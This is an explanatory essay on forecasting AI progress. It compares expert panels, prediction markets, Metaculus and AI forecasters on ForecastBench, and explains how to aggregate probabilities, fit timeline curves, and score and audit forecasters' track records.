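Members of the institute's team defended the design, arguing that a plain question about rapid progress could not be scored because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. They also said that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which is fair, as it was one of 18. But they accepted the criticism of how they had described the result, and by early December they had corrected both the report and its announcement. The corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics sensibly suggest asking each person first for their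 own probability, and then for a prediction about the panel that the organisers can score.

The later AGI answers are another reason to distrust 23% as a probability. The institute has since described the rapid scenario as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which is more than LEAP's definition of AGI requires. It would be odd for the panel to give that scenario a 23% chance by 2030 but AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The difference between averages and medians might explain some of this conflict, but hardly all of it.

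### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus lets anyone with an account enter a probability or a range of dates and revise it as news arrives. The site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction" that gives recent ones more weight. People compete for points and standing, and sometimes for modest prizes. In the autumn 2026 cup, Metaculus (2026) offered $5,000 for forecasts on a new set of topical questions each week.

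On a prediction market, people bet money by trading contracts. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens by a certain date and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, readers usually take this as a 30% probability, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher or lower can expect to profit by buying or selling.

Both methods do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

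Market prices for AGI have an additional problem because a bet ties up money until the contract ends. For example, a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives within five years might trade at 10 cents, while a sceptic puts the chance at 1%. Betting against AGI costs 90 cents and returns 99 cents on average after five years, a gain of about 1.9% a year. A savings account at 4% would do better, so the sceptic has no reason to bet, and the price stays at ten times the sceptic's estimate. At that interest rate, the price would have to rise above 19 cents to make betting against AGI worthwhile.

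A market operator can remove most of this upward distortion by paying interest on the money traders have staked. A different distortion pushes the price down. People who expect AGI to bring either catastrophe or enormous wealth have little use for a dollar they receive only after AGI arrives, so they will pay less for the contract than their probability suggests. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so prices for distant AGI contracts could be too high or too low overall.

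Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so interest rates don't matter to them. But anyone who forecasts AGI for 2045 will wait a long time to learn whether the forecast earned any points, and may reasonably work on questions that resolve sooner, such as next month's election.

Metaculus and the markets also need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding a question's outcome. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that people on these sites constantly exploit such rules. Even careful rules can exclude events that a question was meant to capture. LEAP's panellists gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey wave closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because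 the models were already on the market.

The Metaculus date of about 2033 for AGI also depends on such rules. The site's main AGI question, which dates from 2020, requires one system to pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test, assembling a model car from instructions, an exam in many academic subjects, and a set of programming problems. A system could pass all four and still be unable to replace most office workers, and one that had replaced them might not qualify because it could not handle a robot arm or because nobody had staged the Turing test. The 2033 date is therefore partly a forecast about robotics and about which tests researchers will run. LEAP's definition requires neither robots nor a formal test, so the 17-year gap between 2033 and the LEAP experts' 2050 can't be read simply as a disagreement about how fast AI is progressing.

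### AI systems as forecasters

AI models can now produce forecasts within minutes and on any subject. The main test of these forecasts is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half are "market questions" taken from Metaculus, prediction markets and similar platforms.

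*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found superforecasters still modestly ahead of the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to score higher than the superforecasters on market questions.

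Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a reply called *Not So Fast* a week later. It points out that the human scores all date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once, mostly working alone. The AI systems have since answered later questions and kept improving. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

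Another concern is that participants can copy the market price, which they can see for each market question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) quotes the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated this price, with a correlation of 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what copying would score on the benchmark's scale, which gives 50 to someone who always answers 50% and 100 to someone who is always certain and right.

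| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| The benchmark's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Most of the 527 entries that Dominus tested did worse than they could have by copying the market price. Without the price, the baseline models were barely better than a coin toss, and when they had it, their forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price itself. Cassi's system seems to be an exception, since its score is too high for copying alone to explain. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a few of 527 entries will beat the market by luck, and after a correction for this none clearly does. Dominus argues that Cassi deserves a separate test because the institute had named it beforehand.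 But the institute named it because it was at the top of the leaderboard, so any good luck would affect both analyses.

Better evidence comes from Metaculus, where professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human scores. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

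In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they could not compete. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems and the best people are now about equally good.

None of this reveals much about rare or distant events. ForecastBench includes questions that reach ten years ahead, but most of its questions with known answers as of April 2026 were short-range. Many were also easy. Dominus found that the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100% in half of the market questions.

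Testing long-range forecasts on past events is difficult too. A researcher could ask a model to forecast 2026 as if it were 2016, but the model's training data may include information about 2026. *AI Forecasting in 2026* questions claims of superhuman forecasting that rely on such tests, because many of the people making these claims admit that information about the outcomes leaked into the tests.

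Forecasts of rare events are hard to compare by their results. Suppose one system gives 1% to each of a hundred unlikely events and another gives 0.1%. If none of them happens, which is quite possible under both forecasts, the result barely distinguishes the two systems, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) nevertheless introduces a public dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes.

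AI progress may be especially hard for AI systems to forecast. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. An AI system that searches the web for evidence about AGI will also find the surveys, panels and Metaculus dates that people already use, so its agreement with them may not be independent evidence.

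## Combining many forecasts into one

Every group forecast, whether from a survey, panel or platform, uses a formula to combine many answers into one. When most people think an event is unlikely, the choice of formula can make the result several times higher or lower.

Suppose four people give probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% that some AI milestone will be reached by 2030. Some of the formulas for combining them use odds, o = p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.

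| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n | 16.5% |
| Median | The middle answer, or halfway between the middle two | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then p = o/(1 + o) | 8.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | Raise o to a power above 1 (here 1.5), then convert back | 2.5% |

The highest result is more than six times the lowest. The mean is high because of the fourth person, who contributes 12.5 of its 16.5 percentage points. If the first person changes their forecast from 1% to 0.1%, the mean drops only from 16.5% to 16.3%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 8.1% to 4.7%. The median stays at 7.5%, even if the fourth person also raises their forecast to 99%.

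The same amount of disagreement matters much less in the middle of the scale. Multiplying everyone's odds by 11.4 changes the four answers to 10%, 38%, 56% and 92%. Their odds still differ by the same factors, but all four methods now give between 47% and 50%. Near zero, a tenfold difference in odds can be less than one percentage point, so it has a trivial effect on methods that work with percentages but not on those that work with odds.

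### What the forecasters know in common

Each formula suits a different explanation of why the forecasters disagree. The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the four has the right model of the world and nobody can tell which. The median suits a group whose members are all judging the same evidence and are as likely to be too high as too low. The geometric mean of odds also assumes that errors balance out, but proportionally, so a forecaster is as likely to give triple the right odds as a third of them. If news triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean triples too, which is not true of the arithmetic mean.

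When all four people say 10%, these three methods all give 10%. That is reasonable if everyone has seen the same evidence, but not if each has seen something different. Suppose they all started at 20%, and each then found a separate piece of evidence that lowered the estimate to 10%. Each piece multiplied the odds by 4/9 (from 1/4 to 1/9). Someone who had all four pieces would multiply by 4/9 four times and arrive at about 1%. If they had all started at 5% instead, each piece of evidence would have more than doubled the odds, and the four together would give 51%. With starting odds o₀ and evidence that is independent given the outcome, the formula is

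combined odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀).

Extremising is a rough substitute for this calculation when nobody knows exactly who has seen what. It usually means raising the combined odds to a power above 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two justifications. First, forecasters know that they lack some of the available information, so they sensibly keep their answers closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests. The group has more of the information, so its combined forecast should be more extreme. The second reason applies to the mean but not the median. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can overshoot by only one point but undershoot by many, so random errors pull the mean towards the middle.

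The usual form of extremising also pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is odd for an unlikely event. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) for pushing them away from the base rate that everyone already knows. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. The choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the correction. If the four people in the example all started from 3%, extremising from there with the same exponent of 1.5 would raise their combined forecast from 8.1% to 12.9%. The usual form would lower it to 2.5%. Transformative AI has no agreed base rate, so even the direction of the correction is open to dispute.

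Shared information is another reason to be cautious about extremising. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when experts have similar training or use similar models, their combined forecast should be extremised less, and sometimes moved back towards the base rate. AI researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same product launches, so strongly extremising their average would be hard to defend.

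### Tests on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence for extremising comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters in IARPA's tournament. In the first year, 1,973 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. Baron and colleagues took 80 of the resolved questions and split each question's forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half, based on how the forecasters rated their own expertise. They then looked for the extremising exponent that gave the best (lowest) Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

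For the less expert half, the best exponent was 3.08, which improved the score of the mean from 0.196 to 0.139. For the more expert half, the best exponent was 2.43, which improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148, so the less expert half ended with a slightly better score. Medians needed smaller corrections in both groups. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the exponents after seeing the outcomes.

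Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a formula based on log odds, using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 forecasters. It beat several widely used methods. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) found that most of the methods they compared performed similarly, though the majority did better than a simple average or median.

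In a larger test, a contributor to an online forum applied the main methods to 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, first counting everyone equally and then giving more weight to recent forecasts.

| Method | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
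| Geometric mean of odds, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean, and extremising helped further. But weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the arithmetic mean twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds did. Stale forecasts therefore reduce accuracy more than a poor formula does, at least on a site where people can update at any time. The best row uses 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance.

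The row extremised away from 50% uses an exponent near 1.5, fitted to these questions. The last row takes its exponent from a theoretical formula, which approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows. The theoretical exponent scored as well as the fitted one when it was also applied from 50%. In an earlier comparison on much the same data, an exponent of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and worsened a second score that penalises confident mistakes more severely. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so an exponent that suited the old questions would probably have been too strong for the new ones.

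These tests favour combining forecasts as odds, and they support mild extremising when a group has been underconfident in the past. The events tested resolved fairly soon and, on Metaculus, happened about a third of the time. No group has a comparable record on events like the arrival of transformative AI, so nobody can use past results to choose an extremising exponent for forecasts of such events.

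### When only one of the experts can be right

Some forecasters expect existing methods to lead to transformative AI with more computing power and engineering, while others think a necessary idea is missing. They mostly have the same evidence but disagree about which model of progress is correct, so it makes little sense to treat their answers as noisy estimates of one underlying number.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a case in which one expert gives 10%, another gives 1%, and the listener has no idea whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one expert has the right model, and it is equally likely to be either of them, the ordinary rules of probability give 5.5%.

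A participant in another forum debate gave the example of two surveyors inspecting a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other puts it at practically zero. The geometric mean of their odds is also practically zero, but nobody should sleep there. The second surveyor's extreme confidence is useful only if that surveyor is right, which is the point in dispute.

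Someone who averages for this reason should also change the weights as time passes. In the four-person example, each forecaster starts with a weight of 25%. If 2030 ends without the milestone, the forecaster who gave it a 50% chance has done worse than the others, so that forecaster's weight should fall to 15%.

Averaging odds also causes trouble when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose three experts forecast which of three decades some technology will arrive in, and each gives 80% to a different decade and 10% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives every decade a third. The geometric mean of odds, applied to each decade separately, gives each one 27%, for a total of only 81%. Rescaling brings the total to 100%, but the answer can then depend on how someone divided up the dates.

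The main weakness of averaging is that it needs a defensible weight for each model. The share of survey respondents who hold a theory is a poor weight because it is not the probability that the theory is true. A careless answer of 50% also has as much effect as a considered one. And people seldom report only what their own model implies. A researcher who thinks scaling will work may already have lowered their probability to allow for being wrong, in which case averaging makes the same allowance twice.

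For transformative AI, forecasters seem to disagree enough about models to make the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice, provided that those who give high probabilities have serious reasons for them. The median and the geometric mean of odds are useful checks. When they are far below the arithmetic mean, a minority of forecasters accounts for most of that mean, and their arguments deserve more attention than the choice of formula.

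### From three answers to a whole curve

A timeline has a probability for every year, so combining timelines takes an extra step. AI Impacts first turns each person's three answers into a gamma curve,

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where t is the number of years from the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period. The shape k controls how it begins. With k = 1 the chance is the same in every year that the milestone has not yet arrived, as in Ana's forecast in the first section. A larger k gives a slow start, more like Ben's. Software picks the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers, and then, for each year, takes the arithmetic mean of everyone's probabilities.

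If a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 50% within 40, those answers are compatible with any probability from 0% to 10% within five years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 33.8 comes within one percentage point of all three answers and gives a 3.9% chance within five years. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits almost as well and gives 2.7%. If the respondent thinks the yearly chance is constant over the first decade, the five-year figure is 5.1%. If they are sure that nothing will happen for six years, it is zero.

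A gamma curve can also miss the answers it is meant to fit, because it has only two adjustable numbers to match three points. Adamczewski found that the typical fit to the 2023 data was acceptable, but that in more than 15% of cases the curve was extremely far from one of the points. In the worst cases that point was always the 10% or the 90% answer. The 10% answer is the most informative of the three about the next few years, and in one case the curve missed it by a factor of 13 in odds, enough to turn 10% into either less than 1% or nearly 60%.

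These errors largely cancel out across a large sample. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined curve hardly changed. But a shift of one or two percentage points, almost invisible on a chart that runs to 100%, could be a large part of a five-year probability.

Replacing the mean of the curves with their median makes a bigger difference. For all six milestones that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve was below the mean in the early years and above it later. The raw answers show the same pattern. Researchers' mean estimate of the chance of HLMI within ten years was 18%, and their median estimate was 10%. For full automation of labour, the mean was 6% and the median was zero.

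The published HLMI curve is a mean of the forecasts and reaches 20% in 2031. Adamczewski prefers to use the median and to give HLMI and full automation equal weight. Both changes push the date back, and the resulting curve reaches 20% in 2048. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

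Taking the mean of the years gives a misleading result. For a 50% chance of full automation, the mean answer was 784,000 years and the median was 70, because a few people had in effect answered "never". The geometric mean of odds has a related problem, because many people's curves are at almost exactly 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. Adamczewski therefore tried capping extreme values first. After Adamczewski raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean. The same happens in the four-person example, where raising the two lowest answers to 10% gives 16.1%. Averaging probabilities therefore treats a sceptic's 1% much like 10%.

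Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of all respondents' k values and the median of their θ values, and drew a single curve from the two. The 50% date hardly changed, but the curve was steeper, with less probability in the earliest and latest years. Two methods can therefore give nearly the same 50% date but different probabilities for the next five years.

The simplest summary is the median of people's median years, but it hides the difference between Ana's and Ben's forecasts because both would contribute 2046. Averaging their probability curves gives about 7% by the end of 2030.

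Survey designers can avoid some of these problems by asking more questions. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems would have subjective experience, and separately how likely it was that they never would. Gamma curves leave out the possibility of "never", but the researchers gave it a median probability of 10% and a mean of 29%. A question about the next three or five years would help even more with short-term forecasts, because the answer would not depend on a curve.

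### How many independent opinions a survey contains

A survey of 1,714 people sounds more reliable than a panel of 20, and it would be if everyone's mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each person's error has the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With unrelated errors it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate:

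n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With an assumed correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question are equivalent to 1,714/(1 + 1,713 × 0.2), or about 5, independent forecasters. A panel of 20 with the same correlation is equivalent to about 4.2. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people take part.

Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors are on this question, because measuring the correlation would require many resolved forecasts of AI timelines. It is unlikely to be near zero. If progress depends on something the whole field has misjudged, such as how much more computing power will help, most researchers will be wrong in the same direction. Nobody can detect this from their answers alone, because a shared mistake shifts all the answers together and leaves their spread unchanged.

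The confidence band around the published survey curve shows only how much the average might change if AI Impacts drew another sample of researchers. Grace and colleagues point out that the band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree.

If researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, surveying another thousand researchers would barely increase the effective sample size. Adding 20 people whose errors were just as correlated with each other, but uncorrelated with the researchers' errors, could raise it from 5 to about 9.

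## Scoring a forecaster's record

Adding a second group of forecasters to the researchers helps only if the second group is reasonably accurate, and the usual evidence of accuracy is a record of past forecasts. Such records are hard to interpret because two sensible scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently, and most published records contain too few questions to distinguish skill from luck.

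### Scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score from the previous section is the average of (p − y)². Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it is ln p after a "yes" and ln(1 − p) after a "no". Zero is again perfect, but all other scores are negative, and always saying 50% gives −0.69.

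Suppose Clara and David forecast ten AI milestones, and all ten happen. Clara gave each a 65% chance. David gave nine a 95% chance, but thought the tenth was absurd and gave it 0.1%.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.123 | −0.43 |
| David | 0.102 | −0.74 |

David wins on the Brier score and Clara on the logarithmic score. One question can add at most 1 to a Brier total, so David's nine good answers make up for the bad one. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so if David had given the tenth milestone 0%, his score would have been minus infinity, however well he did on the rest.

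The choice of scoring rule matters most for events that people consider unlikely. If the true chance of an event is 5% and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, as much as saying 48% when the true chance is 52%. The logarithmic score penalises the first error about 13 times as much as the second. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a test of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips gets a better score of about 0.1. The logarithmic score is therefore also worth checking when deciding whose 1% or 10% to believe, although it can ruin a good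 forecaster's score if the organisers resolve a single question wrongly.

Both rules are "strictly proper", which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines to mean that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Counting how often someone was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because a person who believes 51% can say 99% and expect the same credit. A prize for first place can undermine even a strictly proper rule. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes how players just behind the leader do best by abandoning their real probabilities and gambling.

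Many AI forecasts are ranges instead of probabilities, such as "80% sure that it happens between 2030 and 2040". Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score these with the interval score, which is

width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range,

where α is the probability left outside the range (0.2 for an 80% range). Lower is better. If the milestone arrives in 2035, the range 2030–2040 scores 10, and a more cautious range of 2027–2057 scores 30. If it arrives in 2027, the narrow range scores 10 + 10 × 3 = 40 and the cautious one still scores 30. Vagueness costs something, but so does false precision.

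The interval score also gives credit for being close, which the logarithmic score does not. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count, one centred on 60 and the other on 80, when the true count is 190. The lower forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score because it was more spread out and so gave 190 a little more probability. The higher forecast does better on a version of the interval score that combines several ranges, and it would have led a hospital to prepare more beds.

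### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that go on to happen than to the ones that do not. The Brier score combines the two. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same probability, and let qₖ be the probability in group k, fₖ the share of its events that happened, wₖ the group's share of all questions, and f the share of all events that happened. Then

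Brier score = f(1 − f) + Σ wₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)².

The first term depends only on the questions. The second measures poor calibration, and the third measures discrimination, which lowers the score.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. One in a hundred does, so the calibration is perfect, but the forecast is no more informative than a list of their names. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, so events given 10% happened 20% of the time, and this forecaster looks worse calibrated. The second forecaster still gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

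In practice, the best-calibrated forecaster can have the worst Brier score. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on about 1,400 questions about events in late 2025. Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error of the four, 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher calibration error, 0.005, but almost twice Grok's discrimination and the best Brier score, 0.131.

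### Baselines

Whether 0.131 is a good score depends on the questions. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts 50% every day gets a Brier score of 0.25. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, someone who always forecasts 10% gets 0.09, which would be impressive in the first town. On the questions that Liptay and colleagues used, the figures imply that always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.2, so even Grok did better than that.

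Three baselines are common for forecasts of technology. The first is "no change", which predicts that a quantity will stay where it is and that new kinds of event will not happen. The second is trend extrapolation. If the best score on a test rose from 40% to 55% over the past year, no change predicts 55% for next year and the trend predicts 70%. The third is the forecast of an informed member of the public, which shows whether expertise adds anything. The Forecasting Research Institute used all three in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its review of the 2022 tournament, and found that individual forecasters beat the public but not the other two baselines.

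A forecast of no change is a hard baseline to beat when most questions concern unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. This is also a reason to be wary of some sceptics' records. Someone who has predicted every January that AI will not transform society that year has always been right, but they would have the same record whether or not they could recognise a year in which it would. The public's forecasts, however, can become too weak a baseline. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about a year, as AI models overtook them.

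A forecaster can also be compared with other people who answered the same question. This is essential when people choose their own questions, since picking easy ones is the simplest way to get a low Brier score. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question from the forecaster's score and divides by the spread of scores. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the crowd's median at the time the person made it, so that people don't look skilled just because they waited until the day before the deadline, when the answer is nearly obvious.

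### How many questions it takes

Suppose that one forecaster has a true Brier score of 0.18 and another 0.20, and that both answer the same questions. The difference between their scores averages 0.02 but varies from question to question, with a standard deviation s. Over N independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of s/√N. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level, 0.02 has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

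N = (2.8 × s/0.02)².

The answer depends heavily on s. By MacKay's formula, s is at most roughly the typical gap between the two people's probabilities, so at most about 0.1 if they usually differ by ten percentage points. Liptay and colleagues measured a difference of the right size. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.020 on 1,417 questions (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.029), which implies an s of about 0.16.

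| Assumed spread (s) | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 200 |
| 0.16 | about 500 |
| 0.20 | about 780 |

With a spread of 0.16, the worse forecaster still has the better score about 29% of the time after 20 questions, and 11% of the time after 100. If the two people answer different questions, differences in difficulty add noise too. If each person's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 1,600 questions each to tell them apart.

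Hardly any person's record of AI forecasts is that long. MacKay won a university department's tournament for predicting the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. The margin over the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, was 0.002. MacKay calculated that a winner would need a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster.

### Questions that share a cause

The calculation assumes that questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. Results on several benchmarks in the same year all depend on how good the best models are that year, so a person who guesses that correctly will do well on all of them. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.01, 500 questions are worth about 83 independent ones by the formula for correlated errors in the previous section. Adding more such questions can never raise that number above 100, which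 is too few to separate 0.18 from 0.20.

When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also score well by gambling on that event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 American politics in September 2024. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election, but someone who simply assumes one winner has about an even chance of beating all the honest forecasters. When many people or AI systems compete, the top scorer is likely to have made a bet of this kind. The remedy is to score forecasters over several separate periods, because such bets are unlikely to succeed in all of them.

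### Questions chosen after the fact

Someone who assembles a record later already knows the answers, which can distort the record unintentionally. In 2026, for example, a question of the form "Will AI do this by 2040?" has an answer only if AI has already done it. If only the answered questions are graded, all of them will have resolved "yes", and the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities will score best. Paleka and colleagues found that questions that gave away their answers in this way made up at least 3.8% of one published test set and at least 10% of another. A fair test includes only questions that could have resolved either way by now.

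Writing questions from old news reports causes a similar problem, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One question in a test set was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of the questions in that set too specific in the same way.

Even when the questions are real and chosen honestly, a forecaster's score can depend on which ones are counted. One analysis of Metaculus gave its community a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Metaculus replied in *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* that this came from a small subset, and that the score on all its yes-or-no AI questions was 0.207. That is better, but perhaps by less than it seems. If AI questions resolved "yes" 36% of the time, as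 the 899 Metaculus questions in the previous section did, always forecasting 36% would have scored 0.23.

### When forecasters grade themselves

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which gives a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The report publishes every prediction with a verdict and a reason, which most commentators don't do, so anyone can check the grading.

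Some of the hits are generous. The full list, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, includes these three:

- In 2021 the authors predicted that small models would match the best score on the ImageNet image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The model they cite scored 89.53% with about a fifth.
- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would enter one of two hit lists. The reason given for the hit is that a song "already did this", together with another song's 27th place in Germany.
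- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire or build a business making chips for running AI models. The evidence was that Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and that cloud companies were designing their own chips.

The authors say they never edit a prediction after publication, but they note that the 2024 edition broadened the chip prediction to "acquires or builds". Counting these three as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 43%. The authors are not always lenient. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, and they still count this as a miss, although it came true by 2022.

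A bigger problem is that the predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The authors say that most of their predictions were long shots, but at least five were that little would change, for instance that Nvidia's challengers would not weaken its position or that global AI governance would make limited progress. Four of these were hits and the fifth was partly right, as one would expect from a no-change baseline.

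The breakdown by subject has too few predictions to be useful. In their own July 2026 analysis, the forecasters scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, but the geopolitics score is based on only four predictions, and one more hit in place of a miss would have raised it to 63%. Vague wording will make future grading even harder. One of the nine open predictions is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, and the people who wrote it will decide whether it came true.

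The State of AI Report also has a separate web page for its successes, which links to the full list. Most forecasters have only a list of successes, because the public remembers the predictions that came true. If 1,000 commentators each make ten calls by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right and may become famous for it. That person's record is not evidence of skill, since it is the reason we are checking them. A useful check would cover everyone who made such predictions at the time, or only the famous forecaster's later predictions.

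### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasts can sometimes be faulted before anyone knows the answers. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most of them, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One of these was about the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

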